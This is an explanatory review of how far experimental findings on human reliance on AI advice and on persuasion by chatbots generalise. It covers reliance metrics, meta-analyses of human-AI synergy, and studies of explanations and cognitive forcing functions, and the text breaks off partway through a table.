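# How far findings on human reliance on AI and persuasion by AI generalise

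## What is measured and what it means for a finding to generalise

Human reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people's decisions follow the advice of an AI system. Persuasion by AI is the change that a message from such a system, or a conversation with it, makes in what people think or do. Psychologists, computer scientists, medical researchers and political scientists study both by experiment, using systems that range from programs that label a scan or predict whether a defendant will reoffend to chatbots that will discuss almost anything. Some well-known findings are that people accept wrong advice from AI, that they judge badly when to trust it, and that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift their political opinions. Each result comes from particular people doing a particular task with a particular system in a particular year. Whether it generalises,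 meaning that it holds beyond those conditions, depends a good deal on what the experimenters measured.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a state of mind, while reliance is behaviour. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, illustrate the difference with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A judge who distrusts COMPAS after a bad experience may still base a sentence on its score, because no alternative is available or because the score takes some of the responsibility off the judge. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that the wish to save time or effort can also lead people to rely on a system they distrust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of reliance compared with a record of what people did.

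Researchers also study trust calibration, the match between a person's confidence in an AI system and the system's reliability. Someone who expects a program to be right 95 times in 100, when it is right 80 times, has poorly calibrated trust, whatever they do with its advice.

Reliance in itself is neither good nor bad. Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose that two groups of doctors each judge 100 scans, yes or no, with advice from the same program, and that the program is right on 80 scans and wrong on 20. The numbers are invented:

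| | AI right, advice followed | AI right, advice rejected | AI wrong, advice followed | AI wrong, advice rejected | Advice followed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Group B | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75 |

Both groups follow the advice 75 times, but Group A accepts 5 of the 20 wrong recommendations (25% overreliance) and Group B accepts 15 (75%). Since the question is yes or no, a doctor who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. Group A therefore gets 85 scans right and Group B gets 65, while the program alone would have got 80. A researcher who counted only how often people took the advice would see no difference between the groups. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), researchers often make this mistake by treating appropriate reliance as the mere adoption of AI advice.

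The overreliance figure also depends on the denominator. Group A's overreliance is 25% of the wrong recommendations, or 5% of all decisions. If the program were replaced by one that is right 95 times in 100, and the doctors still accepted a quarter of the wrong advice, overreliance would drop to just over 1% of all decisions, though nobody's behaviour had changed. An experimenter who plants errors in half of the advice, to have enough to study, will get a far higher share of all decisions from the same doctors. The 25% may also change, since someone who meets an error in every second case has more reason to be watchful than someone who meets one a month.

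### The two standard experiments

Most experiments on reliance use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, which comes from older research on how people use advice from other people. The participant sees a case and gives an initial answer, then sees the AI's recommendation and gives a final answer. This repeats over a series of cases. The researcher knows the right answer to each case and can compare it with the initial answer, the advice and the final answer.

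Some researchers don't ask participants for an initial answer, so they can report only the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. This measure combines decisions the AI changed with decisions that would have matched anyway. If a participant initially agrees with the AI on 70 of 100 cases and switches to its answer on 12 of the other 30, the agreement fraction is 82%, which looks like near-total compliance. The switch fraction, which counts only the cases of initial disagreement, is 40%.

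*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas that split these disagreements by who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the participant switched, out of those where the participant began with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the participant kept their answer, out of those where they began with the right answer and the AI was wrong. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is the distance the participant moved divided by the distance between their initial estimate and the advice. A person who first guesses 200, is advised 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 0.5, regardless of how accurate the advice was.

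These measures also rest on different definitions of overreliance. Eckhardt and colleagues report that some researchers count it only when a person abandons a correct answer for the AI's incorrect one. A doctor who follows incorrect AI advice but would have made the same mistake alone has not overrelied on that definition, but has on the broader one used in the table above. Two research teams could therefore observe identical behaviour and publish different rates, and a reader who compared the rates would mistake the difference in definition for a failure to generalise.

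*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defends asking people for an initial answer because it lets researchers compare the final decisions with those of the person alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two. This comparison is useful, but having to commit to an answer first may well change how people treat the advice. Outside the laboratory, people often read the recommendation before they have formed a view, or never form one. With a chatbot, there may be no single recommendation to accept or reject.

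In experiments on persuasion, participants read a statement, such as "The government should raise the tax on fuel", and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. The researcher randomly assigns each participant to a conversation in which a chatbot argues for the statement or to a control conversation about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasion effect is the difference in attitude or action between people exposed to the persuasive message or conversation and the control group. The control group is needed because ratings also change when people reconsider, use the scale carelessly, or guess what the researcher hopes to see.

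If the persuasion group moves on average from 40 to 48 on a 0–100 scale and the control group from 40 to 41, the effect is 7 points. Researchers usually call these percentage points, which can be misread as meaning that 7% of people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 7, or one person in ten may have moved by 70 while the rest stayed where they were. The average is the same in both cases, but they could affect an election very differently. There is usually no right answer to compare the new ratings with, so a persuasion effect measures how far people moved but not whether they moved towards the truth.

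Comparing studies that used different scales requires a common unit. The usual one is Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. It includes a small correction for upward bias in small samples. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points, an effect of 7 points gives a g of about 0.25. If the people in the sample mostly agree with each other and the standard deviation is 14, the same 7 points give a g of 0.5. Because g depends on who is in the sample, two studies with different values of g may have found the same effect in points.

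### Other people, systems and years

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define external validity as the extent to which a causal relationship holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. In their example, suppose that an experiment in Memphis in the 1980s found that Head Start, an American preschool programme, affected the reading scores of poor African American children. Would a partly similar programme starting tomorrow in Dallas raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children? The two cases differ in people, city, programme, test and date. Shadish and colleagues occasionally treat time as a separate feature because it can cut across all the others.

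In experiments with AI, the people may be paid online participants or radiologists, and the setting may be a browser window or a busy ward. The treatment is the AI system together with its interface and instructions. The outcome may be a survey rating, a diagnosis or a donation. Variation in the treatment is perhaps the easiest to underestimate, because a label such as "AI advice" covers many different things. Shadish and colleagues give an example from cancer research. In the late 1990s a Boston laboratory reported that a drug called Endostatin shrank tumours, but other researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with doses shipped from Boston. They succeeded after they visited the laboratory and learned how to store, handle and inject the drug. The effect was real, but it depended on details that the original team had not known were important. The wording of a recommendation, or when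 it appears on the screen, could be a detail of that kind.

Whether findings generalise over time matters especially here because AI systems and their users both change quickly. Munger (2019), writing about politics and the internet in *Knowledge Decays*, called temporal validity a form of external validity. He argued that the decay of old knowledge may be a large source of error when the objects of study change fast. The results of an experiment on AI advice go out of date in at least two ways, as developers replace the system and as the public gets used to systems like it.

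Sampling can partly solve the problem for people, since a random sample of a country's adults supports a conclusion about that country's adults. But nobody can draw a random sample of AI systems, interfaces and tasks, because no complete list of them exists. Shadish and colleagues make the same point about treatments in any area where new ones appear rapidly. It is more practical to vary the instances deliberately, using several systems, tasks and kinds of participant, though they admit that no statistical theory then guarantees that the findings extend to the cases left out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the findings of a single study of AI are informative about one specific configuration and are not evidence about the effects of AI in general.

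How much of a finding must carry over to a new setting depends on the claim. Sign generalisation requires only that the direction of an effect carries over. If a conversation with a chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 points in one country and by 2 in another, the sign has generalised but the size has not. The sign may be enough for a theory of persuasion. A campaign manager deciding what to spend needs the size, as does a hospital weighing the errors an AI system prevents against those it causes.

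The claim that people sometimes overrely on AI is close to unfalsifiable, because the rate at which people follow wrong advice cannot fall below zero. It will therefore appear to generalise almost anywhere. A comparison can be tested, such as whether people overrely more on AI than on a human adviser, or less when the AI's advice comes with an explanation, because the next study can find a difference in the opposite direction.

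### The average and the next study

Researchers combine the results of many studies statistically in a meta-analysis. The common random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies between studies. *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, a set of training slides from Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence, describes each observed result as the sum of an overall average, that study's own true deviation from the average, and random error. The variation in true effects is called heterogeneity, and its standard deviation, written τ (tau), is in the same units as the effect. If the effect varies with some feature of the people, the task or the design, researchers call that feature a moderator.

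A second statistic, I², is the share of the observed variation between estimates that is due to heterogeneity rather than sampling error. It doesn't measure how much the effect varies, though people often read it that way. For example, if 40 studies had 100 people each, with an average g of 0.30 and a τ of 0.25, I² would be about 61%. If each study had 1,000 people instead, I² would rise to about 94%, because there would be less sampling error while the true effects stayed just as scattered.

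The statistic that bears most directly on generalisation is the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study is expected to fall. An approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat{\mu} \pm 2\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated average and SE its standard error, the uncertainty about that average. (With few studies a larger multiplier than 2 is needed.) In the example SE is about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.20 to 0.40, comfortably above zero, and most readers would conclude that the effect is well established. The prediction interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.81. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose that researchers also report what proportion of comparable studies to expect on the side of benefit or harm. Here about 12% of true effects would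 lie below zero.

With 160 studies, the confidence interval would narrow to between 0.25 and 0.35, but the prediction interval would hardly change, because more studies make the estimate of the average more precise without reducing how much the true effect varies between settings. For this reason, Al Amer and Lin (2021) caution in *Empirical assessment of prediction intervals in Cochrane meta-analyses* that a confidence interval may not reflect the effect in a future study. Published estimates from new studies will vary even more widely than the prediction interval, because they also include sampling error. In a new study with 100 participants, any estimate from −0.35 to 0.95 would be unsurprising.

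Leaving heterogeneity out of a meta-analysis's model makes the result look more precise than it is. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model. In 26 of them, effects varied between studies by a potentially moderate or large amount, so the confidence intervals were too narrow.

Prediction intervals also have weaknesses. The usual calculation assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a handful of studies gives only a rough estimate of τ. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution in interpreting any single interval, even where the intervals contain the right share of new effects on average. The bigger restriction is that the interval applies only to comparable studies. If all 40 studies had asked online participants to accept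 or reject a label from an image classifier, the interval would describe the next experiment of that sort, but it would give no range for the effect on a doctor who spends ten minutes discussing a patient with a chatbot.

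## Whether people with AI advice beat the better of the two alone

A hospital that buys a program to read scans may only want its doctors to do better with the program than without it, which is called human augmentation. Or it may want the doctors and the program together to do better than either would alone, which is called human-AI synergy. For example, a doctor might read 70% of scans correctly alone and 76% with a program that is right on 80% by itself. This is augmentation without synergy, because patients would get more correct readings from the program alone. Augmentation is the useful measure where the law or caution requires a human decision, while synergy matters when the hospital could use the program by itself.

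*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The search covered work published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 74 of 5,126 papers qualified. These described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

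People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with an average g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). This second average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out each effect size, experiment and paper in turn, so it does not depend on any one study.

The better of the two is a demanding baseline because researchers find out which one was better after the experiment, whereas a hospital may have to guess beforehand. The combination performed slightly better than the AI alone on average (g = 0.30), though the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero.

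### How far the result varies

An average of −0.23 could come from experiments that nearly all found a small loss, or from a mixture of large gains and large losses. It comes from a mixture. I² for synergy is 97.7%, and the supplement to the paper gives τ² as 1.19, so τ is about 1.09, nearly five times the size of the average effect. The standard error of the average is about 0.08. The approximate 95% prediction interval is therefore

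$$-0.23 \pm 2\sqrt{1.19 + 0.08^2} \approx -2.42 \text{ to } 1.96$$

If true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of those in new, comparable studies would be above zero, meaning they would show synergy. The observed results fit this fairly well, with 140 (44%) of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy being positive.

Augmentation generalises much better than synergy. With a τ² of 0.40, its prediction interval is about −0.63 to 1.91, and about 84% of new effects should be above zero. That share may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias towards experiments in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for synergy.

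Some of the variation in synergy probably comes from measuring it in standard deviations (g), because the standard deviation depends partly on how many cases each participant judges. The experiments in the sample ranged from 15 images per participant to 500. Suppose that people average 75% correct, that their true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the combination beats the better of the two alone by 5 points. With 15 images each, chance adds a lot of variation to the scores, and g is about 0.4. With 500 images each, the same 5-point gain gives a g of about 0.9.

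But the unit of measurement can't turn a gain into a loss, so it can't explain why some results here are gains and others are losses. These experiments found a loss on average, but anyone who predicted a loss for the next combination of person and AI would be wrong about four times in ten.

### What goes with gains and losses

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for moderators by running a separate regression for each feature of the experiments. Who was better alone, the task, the type of AI and the year of publication all made a significant difference to synergy, as did the kind of data. Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and the type of participant did not. A decision task asks for a choice among options or a number, and a creation task asks for open-ended work such as a text. A Wizard of Oz system is a fake AI whose answers the experimenters have fixed in advance. The figures are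 average values of g:

| Experiments | Together against the better alone | Together against the person | Together against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Deep learning | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Simpler models | −0.59 | 0.58 | −0.32 |
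| Wizard of Oz | −0.15 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 2020 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| 2021 | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| 2022 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 2023 (to June) | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Explanation shown | −0.25 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| No explanation | −0.21 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Confidence shown | −0.12 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| No confidence shown | −0.29 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The result for creation tasks rests on 34 of the 370 effects, and its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero, though it differs significantly from the result for decision tasks. It has raised hopes that people and AI do well together when they write or design. Vaccaro and colleagues also mention the rise from 2020 to 2023 as a possible sign of progress.

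The other columns show that the gain over the person alone hardly differs between creation and decision tasks, or between deep learning and simpler models. It was also flat from 2020 to 2022, while synergy rose by more than half a standard deviation. The differences are in the comparison with the AI alone. The AI was probably weaker relative to the participants in the creation tasks and the later years, which made the better of the two easier to beat. These averages come from separate regressions and don't add up exactly, but it seems likely that the task, the type of AI and the year partly reflect whether the person or the AI was better alone. If so, the advantage in creation tasks would shrink as AI systems got better at writing.

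Simple arithmetic shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. In a yes-or-no task, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the share of its wrong answers that the person overrides, and *r* the share of its right answers that the person overrides. The accuracy of the two together is *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*, which exceeds *a* only if

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time, a person must be more than 4 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The invented Group A in the previous section managed this by overriding 75% of the wrong answers and 12.5% of the right ones. Group B, which overrode 25% of each, did not. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the person must be more than 19 times as likely. So if a hospital upgraded from the first AI to the second, doctors who were as good as Group A at spotting errors would go from doing better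 than the AI alone to doing worse, even if their ability stayed the same.

People who are better than the AI have the different task of accepting its help only where they would have gone wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at the task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. This is a hypothesis, though they rightly point out that the gains can't come from simply averaging the person and the AI, since an average could never beat both.

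Whether people or the AI do better alone is by far the strongest moderator, but it still leaves the sign of the next result uncertain. In a separate analysis of the experiments where the AI was better alone, average synergy was −0.53 with a τ² of 1.25, so about 32% of new effects would be positive. Where people were better alone, average synergy was 0.39. Synergy and augmentation are the same comparison in those experiments, so we can use the τ² for augmentation, which was 0.49, and about 71% of new effects would be positive. Knowing who is better alone therefore changes the chance of synergy from 42% to either 32% or 71%, which is useful for planning.

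Predetermined division of labour, in which the person and the AI do different parts of the work, made no significant difference. But only 3 experiments tried it, with 4 effect sizes between them, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe quite different outcomes. In one experiment, a model classified some images and sent a person those it predicted the person would classify better. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-written summaries, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. Almost nothing can be concluded from so few cases, though dividing the work is one of the more obvious ways to use the strengths of both.

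### One interface, three tasks

Experiments always differ from one another in several ways, but *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) comes close to isolating the effect of the task. Its 225 participants, American workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, each completed 30 items from one of three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, labelling satellite images, or naming birds. They worked alone, with an AI's answer, or with the answer plus warnings about the kinds of item the AI often got wrong. The interface, the pool of workers and the AI's accuracy were the same throughout.

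Cabrera and colleagues used a simulated AI (a "Wizard of Oz" system). It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups, such as short reviews or similar woodpeckers. Its overall accuracy was 73%, though they told participants it was 90%.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | no significant change from person alone |
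| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues use two tasks to illustrate their strongest moderator, which is whether people or the AI perform better alone. The AI was better than people at spotting fake reviews, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. People were better than the AI at naming birds, and the combination beat both. With the same screen and equally accurate advice, a team would have reported synergy if it had run only the bird task and a loss if it had run only the review task.

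The satellite images fit the pattern less well. People were further ahead of the AI there than on the birds, yet the combination brought no significant gain. Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to the high starting point, which left little to improve, and to participants spotting the AI's errors without being warned. For the combination to help, people apparently had to be better than the AI, and the AI had to be right where they were wrong.

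The 69% and 90% also seem to come from the participants who received the warnings. Cabrera and colleagues report that this condition beat unaided work by 6 to 22 points on reviews and 0 to 16 on birds, and adding the midpoints of those intervals (14 and 8) to the unaided scores gives almost exactly these totals. The AI's answer without warnings produced no significant overall gain in any of the three tasks, and on the difficult woodpeckers it made people significantly worse than they were with no AI. The example is therefore evidence about AI advice combined with unusually specific information about its failures. It is also weak evidence about the size of the effect, because each condition had only about 25 people, and the bird result only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

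The warnings stated how accurate the AI was on each difficult type of review, for example 20%. In a yes-or-no task, reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers on both difficult types would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Participants who saw the warnings followed the AI more on ordinary reviews, which helped them, but they did no better on the difficult ones.

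### Whether the experiments let people learn

People who never find out whether they were right have little chance of learning when to trust an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants could learn. In the typical study, people completed 30 trials in a single session, without practice and without being shown the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, contributing 98 of the 370 effects. All 370 effects came from artificial settings rather than routine work.

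Berger and colleagues compare this with an older dispute about human rationality. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How experimental methods shaped views on human competence and rationality*, reviewed how psychologists had tested people's handling of probability. People's decisions came close to what probability theory recommends when they could experience the probabilities through repeated trials, but not when they only read a description. A psychologist who always used written descriptions would have mistaken an effect of the method for a general trait of people. Researchers could have made the same mistake about synergy if they mostly tested people who had no way to learn how good the AI was.

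The reanalysis gives this idea some support:

| Studies | Feedback | Average synergy, g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All | No | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With AI explanations | Yes | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With AI explanations | No | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The evidence for an effect of feedback across all studies is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.4, meaning that the data are 2.4 times as probable if feedback matters as if it doesn't. Among studies with explanations, the evidence is strong, with a Bayes factor of 21. The estimated difference in those studies is 0.60, with a 95% credible interval of 0 to 0.94. Given the model and its starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. Among studies without explanations, there was no sign that feedback mattered. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations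 mainly help when people can check them against outcomes. That would explain why the averages with and without explanations were nearly identical in the original analysis, since they could hide a benefit in some studies and a harm in others.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for its positive half is weak. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 effects, and its interval extends well below zero. Only five publications in the Berger and colleagues supplement combine feedback with explanations, so something else those five did differently could have produced the result. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. When Berger and colleagues added each of the original moderators to the model in turn, the direction of the effect stayed the same, but this can't rule out a combination of moderators or a feature that nobody coded. They say that their results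 are correlational and that only experiments that vary feedback can settle the question.

Existing findings may also understate the effect of learning. Most studies report one average over all trials, so a participant who blindly follows the AI for ten trials and then works out its weaknesses gets a mediocre average. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, Berger and colleagues found that people moved towards a better-performing AI over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

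Feedback leaves most of the variation unexplained. Berger and colleagues estimate τ at 1.09 with feedback in the model, the same as without it. In the studies with explanations, τ is 0.81. Taking these estimates at face value, about 64% of new effects would be positive with both explanations and feedback, and about 35% with explanations alone. Whether the person or the AI is better alone makes a similar difference.

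It is also unclear whether experiments with or without feedback are closer to ordinary work. Of the 98 effects with feedback, 94 came from experiments that showed the correct answer after every trial. A weather forecaster gets something like that, but a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and may never find out for most patients. Berger and colleagues accept that people learn much less from noisy or delayed feedback. So the usual laboratory study, without feedback, probably underestimates people who can learn on the job, and one with instant feedback would overestimate those who can't.

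### The same comparison with generative AI

The 2024 meta-analysis covered studies only up to June 2023, and few of its experiments involved generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, on a set of studies that hardly overlaps with the old one. AI agents searched the literature, screened the papers and extracted the numbers. The agents found 420 eligible papers and 1,955 effect sizes.

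| | Mostly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, g | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy, g | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| I² for synergy | 97.7% | 93.8% |

Both averages kept the same sign with a different technology. In a field where systems change every few months, this is good evidence that the findings generalise, and better evidence than most single findings provide. The difference between the two synergy figures is well within sampling error, so it is no reason to think people have become worse at working with AI. There is also no evidence that fluent, general-purpose systems have closed the gap between people with AI advice and the better of the two alone.

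The new average doesn't predict individual cases any better than the old one. An I² of 93.8% isn't enough to calculate a prediction interval, because I² doesn't determine τ. For example, about 37% of new effects would show synergy if τ were still 1.09, and about 26% if it were half that.

Some of the moderator results changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, explanations and crowdworkers made no significant difference to augmentation. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation when the AI gave an explanation and less among crowdworkers. Division of labour, which had too few cases to judge in 2024, was associated with more augmentation and more synergy in 2026 (p = 0.031). They call all these analyses exploratory because features of the experiments overlap. Augmentation again depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone, and people gained much more when the AI was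 better.

The AI agents used to automate the review can miss a paper or take the wrong number from a table, and an early mistake affects every later stage. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI model from a different family check more, but they describe their own work here as a sanity check and call for larger independent audits. They also excluded preprints, so most of the systems tested will be older than the ones people use now.

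The larger weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 effects, about 9%, come from experiments that measured the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ systematically from the rest. The other 91% of effects cannot show whether people who improved with AI also outperformed the AI alone.

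## Whether explanations reduce overreliance

Several experiments have found that explanations make people accept an AI's answer more often, whether it is right or wrong. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would help people outperform an accurate AI, which requires overriding a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. For example, if a program shows which words led it to label a review as negative, a reader might notice that it missed the point of the review and reject its answer. Researchers have since tested the experiments' finding with other tasks, interfaces and payments, and it has held under only some of these changes.

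### Why explanations seemed to help

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In almost all of them, the AI alone did better than people did, with or without its help. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

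Explanations can improve accuracy in such experiments just by making people more obedient. Suppose that the task is yes or no and the AI is right with probability *a*. If explanations make people accept right advice *x* percentage points more often and wrong advice *y* points more often, accuracy changes by

$$ax - (1-a)y$$

With an AI that is right 87% of the time, people who accept its advice 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, gain 7.4 points of accuracy without getting better at telling good advice from bad. With an AI that is right half the time, they would gain nothing.

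Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 workers on Mechanical Turk and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions. For the reviews, participants earned 5 cents for each correct answer and a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which nobody could reach by always accepting the AI's answer.

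On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so these effects roughly cancelled out.

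The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer improved accuracy by about 5% compared with showing its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less. Participants could learn this because they found out after each review whether they had been right. The claim therefore held in only two of the three tasks in the study that people cite for it.

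Few participants seem to have used the explanations as intended, to check the AI's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues asked them how they had used the AI and coded a sample of the replies. Of roughly 330 replies from people who had seen explanations, only 17 described using them this way.

### Ratings and stand-in tasks

Researchers often evaluate explanations without measuring decisions. They may instead ask participants to predict the AI's answer, which is called a proxy task, or to rate their trust in the system. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether such results carry over to real decisions. They showed people 24 pictures of meals with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four pictures of similar meals or a list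 of the ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement. In the actual task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Actual task: participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
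| Actual task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the actual task, they preferred and said they trusted the explanation that left them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Accuracy in the proxy task did not reflect this difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance.

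They think the cause is attention, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can judge a meal while ignoring it. When they asked 11 people to do the actual task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them examine the explanations more closely. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that even a standard research method can change how people use an explanation.

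### Making people think first

If people ignore explanations because thinking is tiring, an interface could push them to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 Mechanical Turk workers, again using pictures of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

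Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Buçinca and colleagues call these requirements cognitive forcing functions, meaning features that interrupt quick, automatic decisions.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing functions removed only part of the harm. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not significant.

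Forcing functions did not improve overall accuracy either. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time without them and 57% with them. These figures imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on the three quarters of meals where the AI was right, so the interface made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

The benefit of forcing functions also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored high, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct decisions when the AI's advice was wrong from 2% to 11%. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant.

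This experiment had no group that saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so it provides evidence about when and how to show an explanation, but not about whether showing one is better than showing none.

### The costs and benefits of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice that depends on effort and reward. People given an AI's answer can accept it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the answer. They tend to choose whichever seems more worthwhile.

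Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this in words, but a simple formula captures most of it. Suppose that a correct answer is worth *b* to someone who thinks the AI is right with probability *a*. If they engage with the task, they will be right with probability *q*, at a cost in effort of *c*. Engaging is worthwhile if

$$b(q - a) > c$$

The variable *c* is the effort of solving the task alone or of checking the AI's answer, whichever is less. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking clearly easier. It saves little effort if the task is already easy, and none if checking the explanation takes as long as solving the task.

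To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, 340 people solved easy, medium or hard mazes, with or without the path. The estimates below are on the scale of the statistical model and are not percentage points:

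| Maze | Reduction in overreliance from explanations | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
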